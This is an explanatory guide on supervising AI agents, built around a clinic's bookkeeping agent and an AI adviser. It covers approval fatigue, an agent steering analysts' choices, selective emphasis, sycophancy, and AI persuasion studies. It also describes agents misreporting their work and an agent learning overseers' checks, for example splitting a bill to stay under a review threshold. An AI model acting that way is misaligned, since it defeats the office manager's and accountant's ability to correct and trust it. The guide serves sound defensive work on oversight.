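This version gives no verdict, so she still has to decide. The line about the phone number is probably the most useful, because a fraudster who sent the invoice would also answer the number printed on it. Nobody has tested this message, and acting on it takes several minutes, which she can spare for a few requests a week but not for 240.

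### Between requests: grouping and summarising

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which experts had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's marks on 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses and making sure borderline cases got a fair mark.

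An adviser can help the office manager avoid the same problem by grouping related actions. Twenty entries for printer paper and gloves can go on one screen with a total, provided she can still undo any of them. But a group can hide a bad entry, so the adviser should show new suppliers, changed bank details and irreversible payments individually.

She also needs to know what has happened since she last looked. The agent's own account might be:

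> Processed this week's invoices and tidied up the supplier list.

A summary from the action log, the software's record of each step, might be:

> Opened 22 invoices. Proposed 20 payments. Set 2 invoices aside because no order matched. Merged two supplier records, "Hansen Medical" and "Hansen Medical Supplies". Deleted 1 payment reminder.

The second summary shows her that "tidied up" included a merger and a deletion. If the two Hansens are different firms, she may be the only person who knows. The studies of coding agents showed that agents often misreport their work, so the log is the better source. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also proposes checking an agent's summaries against its raw log.

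The adviser can get a summary wrong too, so ordinary software should do the counting, and each line of the summary should link to the log entries behind it. Anything deleted, sent or paid should come first, because it would be easy to miss in a long list of opened files.

### In doubt: pausing and asking someone competent

If neither the office manager nor the adviser can settle a question, the adviser should recommend a pause and name a person to ask. Passing a decision to someone with more knowledge or authority is called *escalation*.

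Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if its automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress. But the user isn't necessarily a better judge than the check. In Anthropic's experiment, people stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the check did.

Who the office manager should ask depends on what she is unsure about. The accountant can decide how to book a leased scanner, but the nurse who signed the delivery note is more likely to know whether the gloves arrived. If money has already gone to the wrong account, the office manager should phone the bank at once and leave the bookkeeping for later. A useful message includes the question, the documents and when she needs an answer. It also includes what will happen if nobody replies. Normally, a payment should stay on hold.

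Pausing the agent can also be risky. If it has moved half of a supplier's bills to a new record, stopping it there may leave the books in a worse state than finishing or undoing the move would. The adviser should report what is half done and suggest the nearest safe place to stop.

The accountant's time limits how often the clinic can do this. If the office manager escalates 5% of 1,000 payments and each takes ten minutes, the accountant spends a little over eight hours a year on them. At 50%, it would be more than 80 hours, and hiring a bookkeeper would make as much sense. None of the experiments above measured how many more faults people catch when they have an expert to ask, so the main reason to escalate is that the expert knows more.

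### Whether supervising weakens the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues go further than saying that people get tired, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less they know about the situation, yet they must take over when it fails.

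The claim combines a loss of attention with a loss of skill. The fall in Anthropic's experiment is evidence for the loss of attention. Mitchell and colleagues support the loss of skill with research on other kinds of automation, users' own reports and an early brain study of people writing essays with AI, but they ran no experiment themselves. The office manager has no accounting skill to lose, but she could lose her knowledge of the clinic if the agent also took over receiving deliveries and dealing with suppliers.

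Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and people have to keep up with its plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. People might still adapt, since Anthropic's usage data show that experienced users did develop a different way of supervising, but the data don't show that it works.

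Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make the problem worse:

1. An overseer gets tired and approves requests after a quick look.
2. The developer treats those approvals as signs of good work and trains the next version on them.
3. Training favours whatever wins approval, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
4. The next overseer finds even less to object to and looks less closely.

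This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval is used as a proxy for correct action and the two differ. Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as a possibility and don't demonstrate it in a working system, but Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how weak approval could be as a training signal. Its testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, and about 95% late in a session, while ordinary users approved 97% of all requests. These figures come from different groups, but if they are at all comparable, an agent rewarded for approval would gain almost as much from a dangerous command as from a safe one.

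Mitchell and colleagues give three replies to the objection that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary: nobody has yet shown such systems, current rules still require oversight, and training on people's preferences can't correct a fault that people fail to notice. They would accept such training if developers audited the approvals against independent measures. The clinic could ask its supplier to train the agent on the accountant's corrections but not on the office manager's approvals.

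### Which remedies have evidence

Mitchell and colleagues sort the possible remedies into six groups. Parts of some have been through experiments, though seldom with people supervising agents.

| Group | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | First judgment before advice, a choice of whether to see the AI's output, questions at important moments | Partly tested. Forcing steps reduced over-reliance in the experiment on meals, but not with agents |
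| Decision design | Limits on what an agent may do alone, grouped review, automatic checks | Mixed. The automatic check did well in Anthropic's test, and advance rules did badly in Yan's. Grouped review is a proposal |
| Monitoring the overseer | Review times, rates of disagreement, planted errors, audits | Planted commands revealed inattention in Anthropic's test. Whether monitoring improves oversight is open |
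| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI, practice in judging AI output, noticing one's own fatigue | Proposed for overseers of agents |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shifts | Proposed. The fall after 50 requests is a reason to try breaks |
| Role design | Competent overseers, no personal benefit from approval, no targets that reward speed | Proposed, on the basis of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out |

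Two of the monitoring ideas are new proposals by Mitchell and colleagues. They suggest tracking whether the overseer asks for more information when the stakes rise, and checking whether the agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as the overseer tires. They warn that employers could misuse such data to rate staff, and that people may start working to score well on the measure.

Clearer explanations and fuller logs are not enough on their own. They can't help someone who has approved requests for three hours without a break, or whose employer counts the payments she releases per day. Mitchell and colleagues do see a role for tools, which make up several of their own remedies.

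Their role-design group includes the condition that the overseer should have the expertise to evaluate the AI's output, which the clinic fails from the start. A small clinic can't hire an accountant to watch an agent all week, but it can stop sending the office manager requests that only an accountant could judge. It can also make sure nobody praises her for clearing the queue quickly.

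## Preventing advice that defeats the oversight

Suppose a supplier offers the clinic a year's worth of gloves for 2,400 euros in advance or 215 euros a month. The bookkeeping agent proposes paying in advance. The adviser says that this saves 180 euros, that the supplier has delivered on time for three years, and that one payment means less paperwork than twelve. All of this is true, and the office manager approves. But the adviser had also found, and did not mention, that the supplier gives no refunds, that the clinic used fewer gloves after a doctor left, and that the clinic's bank account runs low every August.

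This decision is the office manager's to make, and it has no correct answer because it depends on how much the clinic values 180 euros compared with ready cash in August. Counting right and wrong answers therefore won't show that the adviser has in effect made the decision for her.

### Selective emphasis, agreement and pressure

True statements can mislead through *selective emphasis*, which means reporting only the facts that favour one side. Suppose the office manager starts at even odds, and each of the three facts in favour doubles the odds that paying in advance is better for the clinic, while each of the three against halves them. Hearing all six would leave her undecided, but hearing only the three in favour would raise the odds to 2 × 2 × 2, or eight to one, a probability of about 89%. She could allow for this if she knew that the adviser reports only one side, but the screen doesn't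 show this.

An adviser can also agree with whatever she already thinks, a tendency that AI researchers call *sycophancy*. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions she is right 70% of the time and the adviser 90%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The value of its agreement depends on whether it saw her opinion first:

| How the adviser reaches its view | How often the two agree | How often they are right when they agree |
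|---|---|---|
| Without seeing her view | 66% | 95% |
| Copies her view half the time | 83% | 80% |
| Always copies her view | 100% | 70% |

An adviser that always agrees with the supervisor probably feels the most reassuring, but she can't learn from its agreement whether she is right. The clinic can easily keep the adviser from copying her view by having the software save the adviser's view before the adviser sees hers.

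Pressure makes the supervisor reluctant to spend time checking. "The discount ends today, and 14 other payments are waiting" may be accurate, but it has no bearing on whether the clinic should pay in advance. Repeated requests can also win approval without any new evidence. If the supervisor has a 10% chance of giving in each time the adviser asks about a payment she has put on hold, five reminders give it a 41% chance of approval. The adviser should therefore raise a held payment again only if something about it has changed.

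### Shared blind spots

An adviser that tries to be helpful and complete can still fail if it makes the same mistakes as the agent:

*payments with an undetected fault = agent's error rate × share of those errors that the adviser misses*

If the agent makes errors on 10% of payments and the adviser misses 20% of those errors, 2% of all payments reach the office manager with an unflagged error. If the adviser misses 60%, the figure rises to 6%.

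An adviser that is good at finding errors in general can still miss 60% of this agent's errors. Let *s* be the share of the agent's errors that come from a blind spot both systems have, and *m* the share of the remaining errors that the adviser misses:

*share of errors missed = s + (1 − s)m*

With *s* at 50% and *m* at 20%, the adviser misses 60% of errors. A vendor that had tested it on mistakes by unrelated systems could truthfully advertise that it catches 80%. Halving *m* to 10% would only reduce the share missed to 55%, and running the adviser again wouldn't catch the errors in its blind spot.

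*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how much different models' mistakes overlap. It reports that AI judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. One of its judges assessed 38 other models, all openly available and from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ for today's systems. The direction of the effect is consistent with Ding's finding that models from different companies chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

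The overlap is likely to be greatest when a system advises on its own work. On a second look, it may catch a number it copied wrongly, but if it misunderstood a contract, it will probably misunderstand it again. It may also present its result as though there had been no choices to make.

### The trial with professional analysts

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which one system both did the work and advised on it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts use Claude Code to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's advice programme and recommend whether to expand or end it. The analysts all had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect.

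Each analyst had to make four decisions about the method, each with two reasonable options. Unknown to the analysts, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report, the agent was instructed to argue convincingly for its option, not to distort the data, and to give up its position if the evidence contradicted it. The news report gives the share of analysts who followed the agent on each decision, and Turner (2026) lists the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

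| Decision | Options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Harvest per hectare, or per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | By production, or all equally | 90% |
| How to compare them | Adjusted levels, or changes over time | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | All members, or only those enrolled | 81% |

On average, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. About 86% chose an option when the agent argued for it and about 14% when it argued against it, which gives the effect of 72 percentage points that Herdağdelen and colleagues report.

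Among analysts who had stated a view before the agent made its case, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them and 6% switched when it agreed. The 6% is a rough estimate of how often people change their minds without being pushed, so the agent's arguments probably account for most of the 60%.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the opposite. According to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian news report, the effect on the recommendation as a whole was statistically significant in a simple analysis (*p* = 0.037) but not in the main one, which adjusted for differences between participants (*p* = 0.069). Both analyses tested for an effect in one direction only, which makes significance easier to reach.

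When the analysts made their recommendation, they had a numerical result and a threshold to compare it with, but the result depended on the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme using only the options the coin had assigned to the agent for those decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An overseer who examined only the last step could have found that the recommendation followed from the numbers but missed how the numbers were produced.

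### What the analysts said afterwards

The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, but when explaining them, they often left out where their reasons had come from. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. In the final questionnaire, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as those who said it had taken the lead.

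People asked for their reasons don't usually name their sources, so the 15% figure doesn't prove that the others were hiding the agent's role or had failed to notice it. An analyst may also repeat an argument because it is good. Still, Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on an AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The clinic couldn't tell from the office manager's written reasons alone whether the adviser had made her decisions, even if she answered honestly.

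### How far the trial applies to the clinic

The trial covered one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers also deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences to measure the effect. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, reports their warning that the influence may be weaker in ordinary work. An ordinary agent may lean only slightly towards one option, or towards different options on different days.

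TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's own judgment. The objection has some force, since both options were defensible and the analysts lost no accuracy by agreeing. But if the coin had landed the other way, most of them would have made the opposite choice. If the clinic's owners want its decisions to reflect their values, they have reason to worry about that even when neither choice is a mistake.

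The agent may also have helped. Mediafax reports that 11 other analysts chose to work without AI. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who used the agent, and six of the 11 made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50. The 11 had less experience on average, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the agent. But removing the agent to protect the analysts' independence might have made their work worse.

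Two differences between the trial and the clinic matter more. First, the agent in the trial did the work as well as advising on it, so the trial doesn't show how people respond to a separate adviser. Second, the participants were experts, while an office manager may know too little about accounting to resist an argument about it. She may, however, hold firmer views on cash in August than an analyst holds on how to weight hypothetical farms.

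TecnoAndroid also describes research by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, who ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say "I don't know". Deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI made people much less likely to give that answer. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what people achieved without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. An adviser that is always wrong is an extreme case, but saying "I don't know" is what leads an untrained overseer to ask an expert, so saying it less often could do the clinic a lot of harm.

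### How persuasive an AI can be

The agent in the analysts' trial had to argue honestly and give way to evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems whose only task was to change people's minds. In three of its four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how much further, on average, they moved towards the persuader's side than people who had chatted about something unrelated.

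| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, average of the first two experiments | 13.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In their coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average. In the fourth experiment, AI increased donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did, compared with people who had chatted about something else.

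The AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally it sent 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. With the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Because the limits changed length and speed together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. But across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and more closely than the number of accurate claims did.

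People were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. AI's lead over human persuaders was also larger among people who knew less about the subject (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more), which is a bad sign for non-expert overseers.

Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does little to protect the clinic, because the office manager's belief only has to last until she clicks "approve".

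The clinic's adviser has not been told to persuade her, and she can check an invoice more easily than a claim about national policy. These results are therefore better evidence of what an AI could do to her judgment than of what an ordinary adviser will do. They also suggest a simple precaution, which is to limit how many claims the adviser may make about each payment. With a limit of three, the adviser could still choose its claims selectively, but she would have time to check them all.

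### Training that rewards convincing answers

Training that rewards human approval can make a model persuasive even if nobody asked for it, as in the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), an early experiment on this problem, concluded that an imperfect reward had taught the model to exploit human weaknesses and convince evaluators even when it was wrong.

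They also tried rewarding the model only for correct answers to questions and for programs that passed every test. It became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the training had not rewarded good explanations, so the model's explanations were often unconvincing and led evaluators to choose "unsure". Approval was a poor measure of correctness under both kinds of training.

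The experiment is old for this field, and developers have changed their training since, but its second result still poses a problem for anyone choosing an adviser. The office manager may not understand an adviser trained only to be right, and one trained to satisfy her may learn to reassure her. The clinic could ask whether the vendor rewards the adviser for explanations that help people decide correctly, including when they should reject the AI's answer.

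### Separate advisers and independent sources

Using an adviser from a different developer should reduce the share of errors that both systems make, though they may still make some of the same mistakes because companies train on similar data. A weaker adviser can be the better choice if it shares fewer of the agent's errors. Suppose one adviser shares half of the agent's errors and misses 10% of the rest, while another shares only a tenth but misses 30% of the rest. By the formula above, the first misses 55% of the agent's errors and the second misses 37%. Using a second developer means the clinic needs another subscription, has to do more work to connect the systems, and lets another company see its invoices.

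The adviser should also form its view without reading the agent's arguments. The blogger mvidmar describes this design in Claude Code, where a separate model checks the agent's actions but sees neither the agent's reasoning nor the contents of files. This stops the agent or a misleading document from persuading the checker, but it also withholds information the checker might need. The clinic's adviser can't do its job without reading invoices, so it should see those but not the agent's arguments for paying them.

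Anthropic's experiment on approvals didn't measure how much of the automatic check's success came from keeping it separate.

The office manager also needs at least one source that she can check without the adviser and that neither system can change, such as the paper visitors' log or a supplier's phone number in a signed contract. A folder of scanned delivery notes doesn't qualify if the agent does the scanning, because a note it has misfiled will mislead the adviser and the office manager in the same way.

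In the persuasion experiments, people could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones by the conversation, which is a reason to give the supervisor a source outside it. That source has to settle the question, because Recchia and colleagues' freelancers had access to the whole internet and still became more confident in the model's wrong answers. Keeping such sources takes work. Someone at the clinic has to make visitors sign the log, and the clinic loses some of the convenience it bought the software for.

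### Balanced options and disclosed preferences

Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents present the arguments for both options, and that people state their own view before hearing a recommendation. The trial tested neither remedy, but there is reason for caution about the second, because the analysts who switched in 60% of cases had already stated a view.

The earlier experiments with opposing arguments give only modest support for presenting both sides. For the gloves, a balanced message might be:

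> **Paying 2,400 euros now** saves 180 euros over the year. The supplier gives no refund if the clinic needs fewer gloves.
>
> **Paying 215 euros a month** costs 180 euros more. The clinic keeps about 2,200 euros in its account for now.
>
> **The choice depends on** whether the clinic can spare the money in August and whether it will use as many gloves as last year.

The software should put the two options in random order, because the first may look like the default. This format takes longer to read and suits only decisions where either option could be reasonable. If an invoice has a forged bank account, an adviser that argued for paying it would create unwarranted doubt.

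Turner suggests giving the AI standing instructions to point out each judgment call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. That could have helped in the trial, where the agent had influence through decisions about method that a busy person might not recognise as decisions. An adviser can still overlook a choice, or bury the important one among many trivial ones.

The adviser should also disclose any preference it has. If the software company earns a fee on advance payments, or has instructed the adviser to favour certain suppliers, the office manager needs to know. Preferences picked up in training are harder to disclose, because the model may not be able to report them. The software company could look for them by running the adviser 20 times on the same choice and swapping the order of the options after the tenth run. If the adviser recommends paying in advance 18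 times, it has a consistent preference, which may or may not be sensible.

Nobody in the trial knew about the agent's assigned preference, so the results can't show whether disclosure would have helped. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. This is weak evidence that disclosure would fail, because people learn much less from "an AI wrote this" than from "this AI favours advance payment". Disclosing a preference also shows the non-expert the adviser's verdict, which can itself cause over-reliance. The adviser could disclose financial interests and instructions at the start, and reveal which option it prefers only after she has recorded her choice.

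### Records, and keeping the checks from the agent

Because people's own accounts may not mention the AI's influence, the clinic needs a record of what happened. For each payment she reviews closely, the software can save what the adviser found, what it showed her and in what order, her first judgment, and her final decision. For the gloves, the record would reveal that the adviser had found three facts against paying in advance and shown her none of them. Neither AI system should be able to edit the record.

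Keeping records also has drawbacks. Invoices can contain patients' names, and the office manager may reasonably object to software that stores every change of mind. The clinic should limit who can read the records and how long it keeps them. The records also protect nobody unless the accountant reads some of them, which takes paid time.

The last safeguard is to keep the bookkeeping agent from learning how the office manager checks its work. Suppose the adviser tells the agent that she phones suppliers only about bills above 500 euros. An agent trained to win approval could learn to split a 900-euro bill into two below that limit. This could happen without anyone intending it, since training would favour whatever got paid. The adviser can cause the same problem by sending its objections to the agent before she has seen them. The agent may then rewrite its explanation so that the payment looks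 better to her, but leave the fault in place.

An agent that is never told about its mistakes will keep making them, but the clinic can give it the correct result without revealing how anyone found the mistake. For example, the agent can correct the books if it is told, "This invoice covers collections already paid for on 6 May." Telling it that the office manager compares slip numbers on laundry bills would also reveal which bills she is less likely to compare. The agent could still infer some of her checks from which payments she holds, so she should also check a few payments at random.

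The argument for this safeguard is based mostly on how training works. The 2024 experiment found that a model can learn to convince its evaluators, but it didn't test what happens when a model learns which checks they use.

### What developers ask of their models

The adviser's conduct also depends on the rules its developer trained it to follow. Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) and OpenAI's Model Spec (late 2025 versions) describe how each company wants its models to behave. Both documents change, so the clinic should read the version that applies to the model it is buying.

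The constitution and the Model Spec have much in common on manipulation. The constitution counts selective emphasis and misleading framing as deception if they create a false impression, even if every statement is true. It says the model should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. The Model Spec also mentions selective emphasis, and it forbids the model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda or to be sycophantic. Neither document clearly rules out what the agent did in the trial, which was to argue honestly for an option that its instructions favoured.

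The constitution gives very high priority to not undermining people's legitimate efforts to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. The Model Spec forbids the model to adopt goals of its own, such as preserving itself or evading shutdown. An adviser could obey these rules and still leave the office manager with nothing to decide, because the rules mainly protect her power to intervene, not her ability to judge when she should. The constitution also asks the model to respect people's ability to reason for themselves and not to encourage unhealthy dependence, which is closer to her problem.

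The documents differ most on reporting misconduct by other AI systems. The constitution asks the model to report dangerous behaviour by any AI, including copies of itself, to the people it works for, even if they haven't asked. The Model Spec was less explicit about other AIs and told the model not to take on whistleblowing as a goal of its own. The constitution also discourages the model from going to outsiders on its own initiative, but telling the office manager about the agent isn't whistleblowing in that sense, because the adviser works for her.

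Published rules describe what a company intends, and a particular model may not follow them. The clinic shouldn't leave the duty to report to the developer's general rules when it can write the duty into the adviser's own instructions:

> Report anything the bookkeeping agent does beyond its permissions, even if no money was lost. Tell the office manager before you tell the agent. Show facts against a payment as prominently as facts in its favour. Do not ask again about a payment on hold unless you have new information.

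## Testing the arrangement and keeping overseers in practice

Even with good instructions, the adviser may not help the office manager catch more faults. To find out whether it does, the clinic has to give her payments with known faults and count how many she catches.

### Why accuracy and satisfaction mislead

Suppose a test contains 200 payments, 20 of them faulty. Someone who approves everything without looking is right about 180 payments, or 90%. The office manager, working carefully without help, catches 10 of the 20 faults and holds 10 sound payments by mistake. She is also right about 180 payments, so the two have the same overall accuracy even though only she caught any faults.

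An average can also rise even when people get no better at catching the AI's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that a better average can hide rare but severe failures.

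Satisfaction is no better as a measure. In the experiment on meals, the people who liked their design most did worst when the AI was wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. For instance, people may trust a system because it agrees with them. Eight of the experiments counted how often people agreed with the AI, and eight counted how often they switched to its answer, but neither count separates following good advice from following bad advice.

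### Four comparisons

The clinic needs four results on comparable payments: the office manager alone, the adviser alone, the office manager with the adviser, and someone who always follows the adviser. Comparing the third result with the first two shows whether the manager and adviser do better together than either does alone. The fourth shows how well she would do by copying the adviser.

Always following the adviser usually gives the same result as the adviser alone, unless its answers vary between runs or it sometimes gives no verdict. The clinic should therefore calculate the copying score from the messages that appeared on her screen, and apply a fixed rule, such as holding the payment, when there was no verdict.

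In this invented test, the adviser flags 15 of the 20 faults. For simplicity, we assume that the office manager and the adviser each wrongly hold 10 sound payments, whether they work separately or together.

| | Of the 15 faults the adviser flags | Of the 5 it misses | Faults caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 90% |
| Office manager alone | 7 | 3 | 50% | 90% |
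| Adviser alone, or always following it | 15 | 0 | 75% | 92.5% |
| Office manager with adviser | 15 | 1 | 80% | 93% |

By the usual measures, this is a success. Detection rises from 50% to 80%, and the office manager and the adviser together do better than either alone. But on the faults that the adviser misses, her detection falls from 60% to 20%. The adviser has helped her catch eight more faults but has apparently led her to miss two that she would have caught without it. If she had also caught those two, the pair would have caught 18 of the 20.

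She also catches only one fault beyond the 15 the adviser caught. Reviewing all 200 payments takes her almost 17 hours, at five minutes each. That may be worthwhile if the extra fault is a fraud of 4,000 euros, but probably not if it is a few missing boxes of gloves.

### The two reliance ratios

The table compares totals, which don't show what happened when the office manager and the adviser disagreed. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two ratios to measure this. The person first judges a case alone, sees the advice, and then makes a final decision.

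*relative AI reliance = cases where the person was wrong at first, the adviser was right and the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the adviser was right*

*relative self-reliance = cases where the person was right at first, the adviser was wrong and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the adviser was wrong*

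A low score on the first ratio indicates under-reliance on the adviser, and a low score on the second indicates over-reliance. Someone who always follows the adviser scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

Suppose the "alone" row in the table records the office manager's first judgments on the same payments. She initially missed eight of the faults the adviser flagged, then caught all eight, so her relative AI reliance on faulty payments is 8/8, or 100%. She initially caught three of the faults the adviser missed. If the one she still caught is among those three, her relative self-reliance is 1/3, or 33%. The clinic also needs the ratios for the sound payments, because an office manager who ended up holding every payment would score 100% on both ratios for the faulty ones.

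Schemmer and colleagues tried the ratios on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The researchers selected the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. Some participants saw only its verdict, while others also saw the words that had influenced it.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
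| Average trust rating, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Highlighting made people accept more good advice (*p* = 0.05) without a detectable loss of self-reliance, and a survey of trust would have missed the change. People in the first group mostly stuck to their first answers, which is a simpler explanation for their high self-reliance than Schemmer and colleagues' view that they could recognise wrong advice. On a yes-or-no question, someone who switches at random in a share *q* of disagreements has an expected score of *q* on the first ratio and 1 − *q* on the second, so the two add up to 100%. The first group's ratios add up to 101.5%, so these people were hardly better than chance at telling good advice from bad. The second group's ratios add up to about 108%, which is some evidence that they could tell the difference.

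The ratios leave out every case where the person and the adviser agree at first. The office manager and the adviser both favoured paying the laundry bill before she found that it was a duplicate, so her best catch would count in neither ratio. The clinic therefore also needs to report the detection rate for faults that the adviser missed.

### How many faults the test needs

Five faults in each condition are too few to conclude anything from the fall from three catches to one. If the adviser made no difference and the four catches were spread at random over the ten faults, a gap of at least two catches would occur about 52% of the time.

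A standard formula gives the number of missed faults needed in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two catch rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, whose average is *p*:

*n = (1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

With rates of 60% and 20%, this is (1.36 + 0.53)² ÷ 0.16, or 22.3, which rounds up to 23. Since the adviser misses only a quarter of faults, the clinic needs about 23 ÷ 0.25 = 92 faulty payments without the adviser and another 92 with it. If one payment in ten is faulty, the clinic needs 920 payments in each condition, and the two conditions together amount to almost two years' work.

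The formula assumes a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, separate sets of equally difficult payments, and judgments that don't influence each other. It is also an approximation, and a more cautious version gives 28 missed faults instead of 23. Most importantly, it assumes that the true rates are 60% and 20%, which the clinic has estimated from only five faults. If the true rate fell only from 60% to 40%, the test would need 97 missed faults, and therefore 388 faulty payments, in each condition.

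The clinic can save effort by running the adviser on a collection of known faults beforehand and choosing 46 that it misses. The clinic then assigns 23 at random to each condition and mixes them with sound payments and faults that the adviser catches. The office manager shouldn't learn the answers until the end, or she may notice that the adviser is doing worse than usual and trust it less. The clinic can't use the test's overall detection rate, because the adviser misses a larger share of faults than it would in practice.

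The results describe only this office manager. A vendor that wants to claim its adviser helps office managers in general must test many of them, since all 23 judgments here came from one person.

For choices without a right answer, such as whether to pay for gloves in advance, the clinic can randomly vary which option the adviser favours, as Herdağdelen and colleagues did with their agent, and see how often her choice changes.

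### Planted errors

A separate test may make the office manager more alert than usual. To see how she works on an ordinary day, the clinic can use *planted errors*, which are faults someone deliberately adds to the material to test whether the overseer catches them. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment on approvals were planted errors.

Airports have a similar practice. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that insert recorded X-ray images of weapons or bombs into the images of passengers' bags. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise have almost nothing to find. The systems are meant to help screeners detect threats better, and many countries require them. Airports also use the results to identify screeners who miss too many threats.

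Planted errors may become more useful as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that the rarer an AI's mistakes are, the more it costs to keep people vigilant. If the clinic plants one error a week, the office manager has a reason to keep checking the bookkeeping agent's work even when it makes only one real mistake a year. Because the planted errors also make her more alert, the clinic can't assume that her catch rate will stay the same if it stops planting them.

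Some of the airport images look unrealistic because of visual flaws or implausible scenes, and Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that this could make them less effective. At the clinic, an invoice with a misspelt supplier's name and a round sum of 10,000 euros would test only whether she can tell that an invoice was planted. The accountant should instead copy faults from the clinic's own history, such as the laundry bill that came back under a new number. The overseer must also be able to detect the fault with the sources she has. For example, she can catch a planted bill for a repair that never took place because the paper visitors' log will show no visit.

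The faults must also be harmless. The software should keep a list of planted payments hidden from the office manager and the AI systems, and the bank must block those payments even if she approves them. If she holds one, the software should notify her that it was a test before she accuses a supplier of fraud. Someone must then remove the false invoice from the books. The clinic should tell her in advance that it plants errors, but not when, and use the results mainly to improve the arrangement. She may still resent the testing. She may also start to assume that every fault is a test, so she should treat each one as real until the software notifies her otherwise.

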